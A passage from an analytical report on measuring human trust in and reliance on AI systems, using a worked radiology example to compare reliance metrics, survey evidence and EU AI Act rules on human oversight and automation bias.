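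As in the studies of usefulness and use, people's answers to questionnaires tend to correlate more strongly with their answers to other questionnaires than with their behavior. Sun and colleagues found that their trust scale correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI and at 0.57 with a scale of technology acceptance. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* reports a correlation of 0.635 between trust in AI and positive attitudes to AI, but no significant link between trust and how much a ChatGPT label changed people's acceptance of an answer. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove trust plays no part.

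Surveys could ask about trust earlier, but the question might then change what people do. Someone who has just said she trusts a system may feel bound to follow it. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested this at the University of Lübeck with 149 people, who judged patterns in abstract figures with an AI's help. The team varied whether participants answered a trust questionnaire before the first or the second block of the task, and whether it was long or short. Neither made a detectable difference to how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. With about 75 people in each group compared, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large one looks unlikely.

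Trust and reliance were only weakly correlated in the Lübeck experiment. This suggests that some of the stronger correlations in other studies come from asking people about their trust after the task, although the tasks differ too much to be sure. People's agreement with the AI instead matched the accuracy the researchers had told them to expect. This gives hospitals a reason to tell radiologists how often an AI scan reader is right.

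*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study in which 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their score on the Trust in Automation Scale predicted how long they left the automation on. Critics of trust surveys often cite results like this. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. Whether it was 70% or 90% accurate made no difference, and Ranes and colleagues suspect the aviators thought either level was good enough.

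The workload result is useful because a radiologist with sixty scans to clear is in much the same position. The study found no link with trust, but that is weak evidence that none exists. With 17 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a link as strong as the one Kopka and colleagues found.

### Trust and use across whole populations

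Pollsters measure a population's average trust and total use, and since 2024 the two have not moved together in the United States. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found almost the same rise, from 33% to 49%, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Adoption Is Rising, but Public Trust Is the Real Challenge*.

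Whether trust fell over this period depends on the question and the starting date. Laughlin tracks average net trust in ten AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. It rose from 6.2 points at the start of 2025 to 12.1 that October, then dropped to 8.5 by April 2026. His headline is that trust is declining while use rises, which is true from October, but both rose over the whole period. The brand scores also leave out many people, because on average 58% had no opinion of a given brand. When Morning Consult asked about AI in general, the share who did not trust it at all grew from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

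In Japan, by contrast, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained about 15.5 points in their share of users in the year to April 2026, and trust in both rose too. Net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives the change, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. Data from individual countries can therefore support either the view that trust and use rise together or the view that use grows without trust. The Melbourne and KPMG study fits the second view, since use at work rose while trust fell across 17 countries combined.

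"Adoption is outrunning trust", said Tammy Haddad, who founded the Washington AI Network, when it published a poll with Morning Consult in June. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. It is tempting to conclude from such figures that trust has nothing to do with use. But national averages can't show that, as some invented figures for one country make clear:

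| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust AI | 50% | 40% |
| Use among people who trust it | 40% | 60% |
| Use among people who don't | 25% | 43% |
| Use in the whole population | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Correlation between trust and use | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Trust fell by ten points and use rose by 17, yet in both years people who trusted AI were more likely to use it. The correlation between trust and use across individuals hardly changed, and it is about as strong as the one Patton and Wickens found. Something other than trust increased use among both people who trusted AI and people who didn't. The chatbots may have improved, or employers may have started to pay for them.

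A strong correlation between trust and use across countries doesn't show that trust strongly predicts what individuals do. Laughlin reports net trust in ChatGPT of 80 in Nigeria and 3 in Canada. If Nigerians also use it far more, the correlation across countries could be very high even though trust barely predicted which Nigerians use it. Averaging over a thousand respondents removes most of the individual differences in workload, self-confidence and answering habits that obscure the link between a person's trust and behaviour. Countries also differ in age, income and the alternatives to AI, any of which could raise both trust and use.

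A hospital that wants to know which of its doctors will accept wrong AI readings needs the correlation between stated trust and behaviour across individuals. A company planning its data centres needs the national trend. A ministry considering whether to fund a campaign to raise trust needs to know how a person's use of AI changes when her own trust changes, which neither the correlation nor the trend shows.

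### Following the same people

To find that out, researchers have to question and observe the same people more than once. They could ask radiologists about their trust in the scan reader, and their confidence in reading scans alone, before each of several sessions spread over a few months. The Lübeck result suggests that asking these questions wouldn't change the doctors' behaviour much. If each doctor settled 40 disputed readings instead of 15, the reliability of the behaviour measure would rise from about 0.6 to 0.8. With 400 doctors, the margin of error on the correlation would be about 0.1 either way, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.15 from one of 0.35. Few hospitals employ 400 radiologists, so several would have to take part.

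The researchers could then use the same data to test two links. The first is whether more trusting doctors accept more readings, as in Patton and Wickens's review. The second is whether each doctor accepts more readings in sessions when her trust is higher than usual for her. If the second link is strong and the first is weak, a trust questionnaire would be useful for noticing a change in a department but nearly useless for picking out the doctors who need help. Some sessions should use a version of the software with a different error rate, and others should use the unchanged version. Otherwise, a strong second link might only show that doctors notice when the software gets worse.

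Pollsters already have much of what they need to test whether trust predicts AI use across a whole population. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on questions about AI use that the research organisation asked Americans in April, August and November 2025. A pollster could ask the same people the same questions about trust and use each time and, with their permission, measure their use from their devices instead of relying on their memories. If people whose trust fell later used AI less than similar people whose trust held steady, distrust would be slowing the spread of AI even if total use grew. If use grew equally fast in both groups, a government would have little reason to expect lower uptake when trust falls.

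## How appropriate reliance is measured

Trust scores predict only a little of what people do, so a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists catch mistakes made by an AI that reads scans has good reason to watch them work. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to turn such observations into a number, and some of them lead to opposite conclusions about the same doctors.

### One hundred scans and two groups of radiologists

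Suppose two groups of radiologists check the same 100 scans for tumours. They judge each scan without the AI, then see the AI's reading and make a final decision. Both groups happen to make the same first judgements. These judgements and the AI's readings are both right on 45 scans and both wrong on ten. Only the AI is right on 30 scans, and only the doctors are right on 15. On their own, the doctors would get 60 scans right and the AI 75.

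Nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them, so the groups differ only in how they handle the 45 disagreements:

| First judgement | AI's reading | Final decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | 29 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 14 |

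Both groups make 75 right decisions, the same number as the AI alone. Group A corrected six of the AI's 25 errors but also rejected six of its correct readings, while Group B corrected one error and rejected one correct reading. Group A made a good trade-off if the six errors were missed tumours and the six correct readings were of healthy patients, who then came back for a second scan. Accuracy gives missed tumours and false alarms the same weight, as do most of the measures that follow.

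The simplest ones are plain fractions:

- agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions
- switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / first judgements that differed from the AI's
- over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice
- under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 88/100 = 88% | 98/100 = 98% |
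| Switch rate | 33/45 = 73% | 43/45 = 96% |
| Over-reliance | 19/25 = 76% | 24/25 = 96% |
| Under-reliance | 6/75 = 8% | 1/75 = 1% |

Agreement and switching show how much the doctors rely on the AI, but not whether they should. Over-reliance and under-reliance come closer to showing that, though researchers don't all compute them the same way. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for over-reliance that counts only the cases where the AI's advice turned a right first judgement into a wrong one, and divides them by all the cases where the doctor and the AI first disagreed. By that formula, Group A's over-reliance is 9/45, or 20%, instead of 76%. If a regulator set a ceiling of 25% without specifying the formula, Group A's hospital could pass or fail on the same data, depending on which formula was used.

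### Counting only the disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to fractions that include cases where the AI merely confirms what a person already thought. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a tumour, her over-reliance goes up, although she would have missed it anyway. They think it matters ethically whether the AI talked her into the mistake. So they collect a first judgement, set aside the cases in which the AI agrees with it, and compute two ratios:

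- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first judgements corrected by following right advice / all wrong first judgements that met right advice
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first judgements kept against wrong advice / all right first judgements that met wrong advice

Group A has a RAIR of 24/30 = 0.80 and an RSR of 6/15 = 0.40. Group B has a RAIR of 29/30 = 0.97 and an RSR of 1/15 = 0.07. Group B scores higher on RAIR and much lower on RSR because its doctors nearly always defer to the AI.

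Neither ratio means much without the other. A doctor who switched to the AI's answer at random 80% of the time would have a RAIR of 0.80 and an RSR of 0.20. Anyone who switches without regard to whether the AI is right has ratios that add up to 1. Group A's ratios add up to 1.20 and Group B's to 1.03, so Group A can tell good advice from bad to some extent, while Group B hardly can.

The same calculation suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged online whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. Without explanations, participants had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, and Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched 30% of the time when the model was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they seem to have been reluctant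 to switch at all. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the model switched 39% and 31% of the time. This wider gap may reflect better judgement, but it could easily be chance, because each of the four percentages has a standard error of about three points.

A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but people overruled wrong advice no more often (38% of the time with explanations, 40% without). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

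RSR also overstates how well doctors catch the AI's errors when they make the same mistakes themselves, because it leaves those cases out. Group A has an RSR of 0.40 but stopped only 24% of the AI's errors. Another group might disagree with the AI on two of its 25 errors and stand firm both times. That group's RSR would be 1.00, even though 23 errors would reach patients.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when people do better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone. Neither group of radiologists met that standard, nor did the people who judged hotel reviews.

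### How far the AI sways people

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, measure the sway, or "dominance", that an AI system has over people's decisions. They call its harmful side automation bias and its helpful side algorithm appreciation. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, develop this into a long list of measures, among them:

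- dominance strength = changes of mind / all recommendations
- dominance orientation = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong one) / all changes of mind

Group A changed its mind on 33 scans, 24 times for the better and nine for the worse, which gives a strength of 0.33 and an orientation of (24 − 9)/33 = 0.45. Group B's figures are 0.43 and 15/43 = 0.35. The AI changed Group B's mind more often, but each change helped less on average.

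Campagner and colleagues score automation bias as an odds ratio, where N is the number of cases, G the number in which people gave up a right judgement for wrong advice, and K the number in which they kept it:

automation bias = [G / (N − G)] × [(N − K) / K]

Group A scores about 1.5 and Group B about 16. A score of 1 means that people gave in to wrong advice as often as they resisted it, which is an RSR of 0.5. The paper gives an RSR of 0 for that point, but this is impossible under its own formula. The scheme also uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for a doctor who drops a wrong judgement for the AI's right one, although the other schemes treat over-reliance as a fault.

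The best argument for the approach comes from two of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalyse. Twelve radiologists read knee scans, and seven orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in spinal X-rays. Their final decisions matched the AI's advice at almost the same rate, 71% and 72%. Campagner and colleagues then compared the doctors' agreement with the AI before and after they saw its advice, correcting for chance. The advice made no difference to agreement on the knee scans (0.00) and a clear difference on the X-rays (0.27). The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%, and two readers that accurate would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions without consulting each other if their mistakes were unrelated.

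The summary score, "appropriate influence", is less convincing. When a doctor and the AI are both right, the case counts as a success only if the doctor then feels more confident, which is impossible for a doctor who was already certain. This may be why the X-ray study scores −0.22, worse than chance, even though the advice doubled the doctors' odds of being right. The doctors also report their own confidence, so a measure meant to go beyond attitudes partly depends on a questionnaire.

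### Following too often, or on the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two faults that call for different remedies. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

To tell these apart, Guo and colleagues compare actual results with those of an ideal chooser, who picks the better answer whenever the person and the AI disagree. The ideal chooser would get 90 of the 100 scans right, all but the ten that everyone gets wrong. The AI alone gets 75, so the most anyone could gain over it is 15 scans. They then work out how well an ideal chooser would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the real group does. Group A sided with the AI in 33 of the 45 disagreements. An ideal chooser would follow the AI on the 30 scans where it is right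 and on three where it is wrong, finishing with 87. Group B sided with the AI 43 times, so even an ideal chooser would have to follow it on 13 scans where it is wrong, finishing with 77.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 90 | 90 |
| Best score at the group's own rate of following | 87 | 77 |
| Actual score | 75 | 75 |
| Reliance loss | 3/15 = 0.20 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| Discrimination loss | 12/15 = 0.80 | 2/15 = 0.13 |

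Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by choosing the wrong cases at that rate. Group A follows the AI about as often as it should but needs help recognizing which readings to doubt. Group B needs to defer less often. Its discrimination loss is small because it almost always accepts the AI's readings, which leaves it few choices to make, so the small loss doesn't show that it chooses well.

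The score of 90 assumes that something in each scan could have shown the doctors whether they or the AI was right. If the AI's wrong readings look like its right ones, the sensible policy is to follow it in every disagreement, because it is right in 30 out of 45. Group B would then be behaving almost perfectly, despite an RSR of 0.07. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point about random errors. Guo and colleagues address the problem by also computing a more cautious ideal, which groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

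Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows why it matters to distinguish how often people follow an AI from which questions they follow it on. People answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, and explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their results. The experimenters suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their results very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt them far more, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

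Guo and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment with hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser gained little from having both judgments, so the experiment could not have shown good teamwork under any measure of reliance.

### Novices and simulated AI

Measures of reliance raise the same questions as trust scales about definition, sampling and stakes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Ten used over-reliance, under-reliance or similar fractions, ten used RAIR and RSR or a close relative, and two used the dominance view. They conclude that researchers have not yet agreed on a metric. Vereschak and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement in trust experiments five years earlier.

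Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mainly laypeople and paid crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Online participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment lost 12 cents for a wrong decision, so the objection that paid volunteers have nothing at stake applies here almost as strongly as to questionnaires. A radiologist knows more than these participants, risks more and has less time, so her RSR could be higher or lower than theirs.

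Raees and Papangelis add that most studies record one-off encounters and so miss how reliance changes as people get used to a system. Most also use tasks with a fixed right answer, but a chatbot's summary of a patient's history may have no single right answer. Where the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who measures a tumour at 20 millimetres, sees the AI's estimate of 30 and settles on 25 has a weight of 0.5.

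*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) makes the broader argument that, in research on AI for clinicians, measures of trust and reliance miss other ways AI can be useful. An AI scan reader that moved urgent cases to the top of the list might help many patients without changing any diagnoses, but it would have no RAIR.

### How many mistakes a test needs

Group A's RSR of 0.40 comes from 15 scans. By the usual approximation, its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 15) = 0.25, so the true figure could be from about 0.15 to 0.65. A hospital couldn't tell from this whether its doctors miss or catch most of the AI's errors on scans they had first judged correctly.

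To bring the margin down to 0.10, a doctor would have to face about 92 scans on which she is right at first and the AI is wrong. The better the AI, the longer she has to wait for them. If she starts out right on 60% of the scans that the AI gets wrong, as in the example, she needs to read this many:

| AI's error rate | Scans per doctor |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 610 |
| 5% | about 3,100 |
| 1% | about 15,400 |

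A doctor who reads sixty scans a day would need about a year of work to read 15,400. A hospital can get a precise average much sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but that average won't show which doctors need help.

If doctors' true RSRs have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, an RSR calculated from 15 cases has a reliability of about 0.6, and one calculated from three cases has a reliability of about 0.2. Trust scales often reach 0.9, so they are more reliable, although they may measure something other than appropriate reliance.

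Experimenters often make up for the shortage of model errors by selecting cases that include more of them. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right about 86% of the time, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half. Even so, with 16 reviews each, a typical participant saw only four or five where they were right and the model was wrong. People may also treat an adviser that is wrong half the time differently from one that is wrong one time in seven.

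Published estimates based on few cases can be imprecise. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that list the features the AI used. They lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. A designer can't tell from ranges this wide whether the examples do more good than harm.

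### Whether deciding first changes the decision

RAIR and RSR can be measured only if people record their own decision before they see the AI's advice. Many researchers also recommend this order as a safeguard because they believe it makes people think. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, and another in which veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

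Their own experiment found the opposite. They recruited 300 people online to imagine working in a university's student support office and predict, from grades and personal details, which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI made a prediction for each student and got four wrong. About half of the participants saw its prediction straight away, and the rest had to decide first. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for those who decided first. If people who saw the prediction straight away accepted half of the wrong ones, those who decided first would accept about 61%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's prediction.

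This result could easily not hold elsewhere. Everyone saw the same four errors, and one or two of the students in those cases may have had records that made the wrong prediction look plausible on a second reading. The participants also had no stake in the outcome. Cabitza and Campagner compared ways of combining doctors with AI on four medical tasks and found that none was best on all four, so the effect of deciding first may well depend on the task.

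If the order does change people's decisions, then measuring RAIR and RSR can apparently alter the behaviour being measured, because people are asked for a decision beforehand. Trust questionnaires may not have this problem, since asking people about their trust beforehand made no detectable difference to what they did in the Lübeck experiment. If a hospital tests its radiologists by asking for a decision first, but in daily work the AI's marks are already on the scan when they open it, the hospital may be measuring behaviour that occurs only in the test.

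Spillner and colleagues recommend evaluating a system in the workflow that people will use. For many systems, that would mean giving up RAIR and RSR and going back to over-reliance and under-reliance, which need no first judgement. This would bring back the problem that Schemmer and colleagues identified, because nobody would know which mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

### Logs from everyday use

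Logs of real work avoid several of these weaknesses. They record people doing their own jobs over months, with something at stake, and in larger numbers than an experimenter could afford. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can produce especially detailed logs. A programmer who uses a coding agent may approve or refuse each step, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

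The maker of a coding agent might report that users approved 95% of 100,000 proposed actions. Like a hospital's override rate, that figure doesn't show whether users refused the right actions.

How often people interrupt an agent is also hard to interpret. They may interrupt often because they are catching errors or because they have changed their minds about what they want. Someone who never interrupts may have an excellent agent or may not be watching it.

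Most logs also don't record what the user thought before seeing the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues argue that without this first judgement, agreement can't show whether the AI influenced anybody. For example, a programmer who approves a suggested line of code may have been about to type it herself. Logs without known right answers measure reliance well, but they don't show whether it was appropriate.

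An audit of a small random sample would supply much of what is missing. Suppose auditors find 12 mistakes in 400 approved actions (3%) and 60 in 200 refused ones (30%). Scaled up, users approved about 2,850 mistakes and refused 1,500, so they stopped roughly a third of the agent's errors. They also refused about 3,500 good actions, or 4% of all the good ones. The estimate is rough because the 3% could plausibly be between 1.3% and 4.7%, which puts the share of errors stopped between about 25% and 54%. But it covers real work, and a larger sample would narrow the range.

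Auditors can measure appropriate reliance only where they can find out what the right answer was. They can run tests on code, though the tests may miss errors. Many patients who have a scan never have the biopsy or later scan that would show whether it was read correctly. When an agent has drafted a difficult email, the auditor may be no better than the user at judging the draft.

### What would settle it

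Hospitals need to know whether any of these measures predicts how many of the AI's errors doctors stop in ordinary work, and whether it does so better than a trust questionnaire. A test would need the same radiologists to fill in a short trust scale and then read archived scans with known outcomes, at their normal pace, using an AI scan reader that makes its usual kinds of mistake. Each radiologist would be randomly assigned either to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's marks or to see the marks at once. A second session a month later would show whether the doctors who did well the first time did well again.

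For the next six months, auditors would follow up a random sample of the system's readings that each doctor accepted or rejected in daily work. At 60 scans a day for 120 days, a system that is wrong 5% of the time would make about 360 mistakes on 7,200 scans. Daily work would supply the errors that a test session lacks, if the hospitals paid someone to find them.

If scores from the test sessions predicted the share of errors stopped in daily work far better than the trust scale did, regulators could reasonably ask for test sessions. The same data would show whether RSR, discrimination loss or the plain share of errors stopped in the sessions was the best predictor, and so which score to use. If doctors behaved differently in the two conditions assigned by coin toss, test sessions would have to copy the order in which doctors see the AI's advice at work. If neither the sessions nor the trust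 scale predicted much, a hospital would do better to spend its money on auditing daily work.

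## Which evidence suits which oversight decision

Test sessions and audits can show a hospital whether its radiologists stop an AI's mistakes. They don't help a parliament decide whether hiring software needs a law, and an audit of daily work comes too late for a regulator deciding whether to allow the sale of an AI that reads scans. Governments and the organisations that use AI face at least four decisions, and surveys have a different use in each.

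| Decision | Evidence that answers it | What a survey can add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to regulate, and which harms come first | Records and tests of harm, with the number of people each use affects | Which risks people would accept, and harms that nobody reported |
| Whether a system may be deployed | Error rates for the people it will serve, compared with the alternative | Whether people would avoid the service |
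| Whether human review counts as a safeguard | How many errors reviewers catch, and how many right outputs they overturn | Why reviewers miss errors |
| Whether safeguards hold in use | Audits, planted errors and complaints | Signs of change, and the experience of people who appear in no log |

### Whether to regulate, and which harms come first

To rank harms, a legislator needs to know roughly how many people each one affects and how badly. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants a year, while scan-reading software misses 500 tumours that a doctor alone would have found. The hiring software should come first only if a missed tumour is less than 40 times as bad as a lost chance of a job. Researchers can estimate the two counts from tests, audits and court cases. How much worse a missed tumour is remains a value judgement, and a survey can help with it.

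In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the lasting harm to victims, who are mostly women and children, and the spread of "nudification" apps. A survey question about trust in AI would not help establish either one. If one adult in a hundred had been a victim, a poll of 1,000 adults would include about ten, and even if all ten had stopped trusting AI, the share of people who trust it would fall by only one percentage point.

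A survey for this decision should ask about specific uses, such as software that decides which scans a doctor reads first. Researchers can assign the uses to respondents at random, as the Melbourne and KPMG team did, and also tell them who runs the system and what happens to someone when it makes a mistake about them.

The survey should also make people choose, which the Melbourne study's questions about safeguards didn't. It could ask whether they would accept some extra missed tumours to get scan results on the same day instead of after two weeks. One group would be told to expect one extra miss in 10,000 scans, and others three, ten or thirty. If 72%, 55%, 31% and 12% said yes, about half the public would accept four extra misses per 10,000 scans for the faster result. With 2,000 respondents, each group has 500 people and a margin of error of about four points. People find tiny risks hard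 to judge, so the team should also ask about tumours found instead of tumours missed and check whether the answers change.

The survey should also ask whether people have been harmed, but rare harms are hard to measure this way. Suppose software has wrongly stopped the benefits of 0.5% of adults. A survey of 5,000 would include 25 of them. If 1% of the other respondents reported this harm by mistake, they would add about 50 false reports, and the survey's estimate would be three times the true rate. Follow-up questions (which office, what month, what happened next) would help identify many of these false reports.

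Errors in the other direction are harder to fix, because people often don't know that software was involved in a decision. Respondents can still say that an agency refused them, whether it gave a reason, and whether they could get a person to review the decision. With their permission, researchers could then check the agency's records to see what part software played.

The best reason to survey trust in AI is to reach non-users, who leave no logs. A claimant who gave up halfway through the form, for example, may appear in no record. The sample therefore can't come only from online panels, which may miss such people. Polls on whether people want more regulation are some indication of public consent, but legislators who already know that most people want rules learn little from asking again.

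### Whether a system may be deployed

A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI system that reads scans needs its error rates on the kinds of patient it will serve, and the error rates of whatever it would replace. An average can hide differences between groups of patients, and a trial may include too few patients from one group to reveal them. If a trial contains 300 tumours and the system misses 10% of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If only 30 of those tumours are in children and the system misses three, the margin for children is about 11 points, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the system is safe for them.

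The AI Act already requires makers to provide some of this evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the technical documentation must give a system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for specific groups. The amended Act also lets makers of high-risk systems test them in real conditions before sale, but doesn't require them to.

Error rates don't settle what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from other researchers in which the maker of hiring software promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, yet the person overseeing it may still judge the result fair. European discrimination law has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context, so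 neither the maker's 80% nor the overseer's instinct is the last word. (With ten people in each group, one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. A regulator would want far more applicants before drawing any conclusion.)

A survey has one serious use here, because a more accurate system can do less good if people avoid it. Suppose 70% of women attend breast screening and doctors find 80% of the tumours among those who attend, which is 56% of all tumours. An AI raises the detection rate to 84%, but attendance falls to 60% because some women don't want software to read their scans. Screening then finds about 50%. A health ministry ought to know about that risk before it buys the system. But women who tell a pollster they would stay away might still come, so the ministry would do better to mention the software in a random half of its invitation letters and compare attendance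 between the two groups.

Trust surveys are a weak measure of the system itself. Nobody has shown that even the most popular trust scale can distinguish an AI scan reader that misses 5% of tumours from one that misses 10%. Before deployment, most respondents won't have used the system, so their scores will reflect the demonstration and the maker's reputation.

### Whether human review counts as a safeguard

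Organisations often answer worries about an AI system by promising that a person will check its output. How much protection the promise gives is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers look at all of them, catch 24% of the errors (the share that the better group of radiologists stopped in the last section's example) and wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,500 right outputs:

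errors after review = 500 − 120 + 95 = 475

The checking removes 25 errors, or one in twenty. At two minutes a case, the reviewers spend about 333 hours, or about 13 hours for each error removed.

The same reviewers look better or worse depending on the system they check:

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right outputs overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
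| 10% | 1,000 | 240 | 90 | 850 |
| 5% | 500 | 120 | 95 | 475 |
| 2% | 200 | 48 | 98 | 250 |
| 1% | 100 | 24 | 99 | 175 |

These reviewers add as many errors as they remove when the AI is wrong 4% of the time, and add more than they remove when it is wrong less often. Real reviewers might overturn the AI less often as it improves, but a hospital shouldn't assume so without checking.

Counting all errors equally can understate the reviewers' value. Suppose the 500 errors are missed tumours, the 95 wrong overturns are healthy patients called back for a second scan, and a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a needless callback. Total harm then falls by 22%, and the reviewers spend under three hours for each tumour they find, which many hospitals would accept.

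Deciding whether to require human review of an AI's output depends on the AI's error rate, the share of errors the reviewers catch, the share of correct outputs they overturn, and how serious each kind of mistake is. Trust scores don't measure any of these. Two hospitals whose radiologists trust the software equally could have quite different results. A survey of patients could mislead a ministry, since the promise of a human check can raise trust even if the check catches few errors. A survey of the reviewers would be more useful, because they can explain why they miss errors.

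A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. If two such reviewers work independently and either can reject an output, they stop 211 of the 500 errors but overturn 189 correct outputs, which leaves 478 errors, three more than with one reviewer. The AI Act requires this kind of double check for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd by camera, with possible exceptions for the police and border control. The rule can still make sense, because stopping the wrong person may be much worse than failing to recognise the right one.

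### What European law requires of human review

The AI Act's main rule on review is *Article 14*, cited here from the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

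Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's 2026 amendment moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A scan reader model already on sale by then stays outside the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. If the maker intends it for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety law protects people at least as well.

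Once it applies, Article 14 won't require anyone to measure reliance. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but a hospital could meet that duty on paper with reviewers who catch one error in fifty. Similarly, the amended rule on AI literacy requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

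Laux and Ruschemeier think the law can be read more strictly. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that somebody has to check whether the measures against automation bias worked, and that a warning in the manual shouldn't be enough. They also point out that the Act makes the maker responsible for raising awareness of this bias, though the hospital sets the workload. They think the hospital should share the duty for the causes it controls.

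A court would struggle to enforce this. One accepted mistake doesn't prove automation bias, since a careful reviewer might have made it too, and re-enacting the review process as an experiment afterward would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would want to do this.

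But the standards bodies haven't finished. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they have missed two deadlines and published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. A standard on human oversight could still require the two rates in the sum above, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs overturned.

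Ben Green made the underlying complaint before the Act became law, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. He argued that people often can't do the checking that such policies expect of them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty software. The Act also depends on people being able to do this checking when it sorts systems by risk. A maker may decide that a system on the list of sensitive uses isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system meant only to support them.

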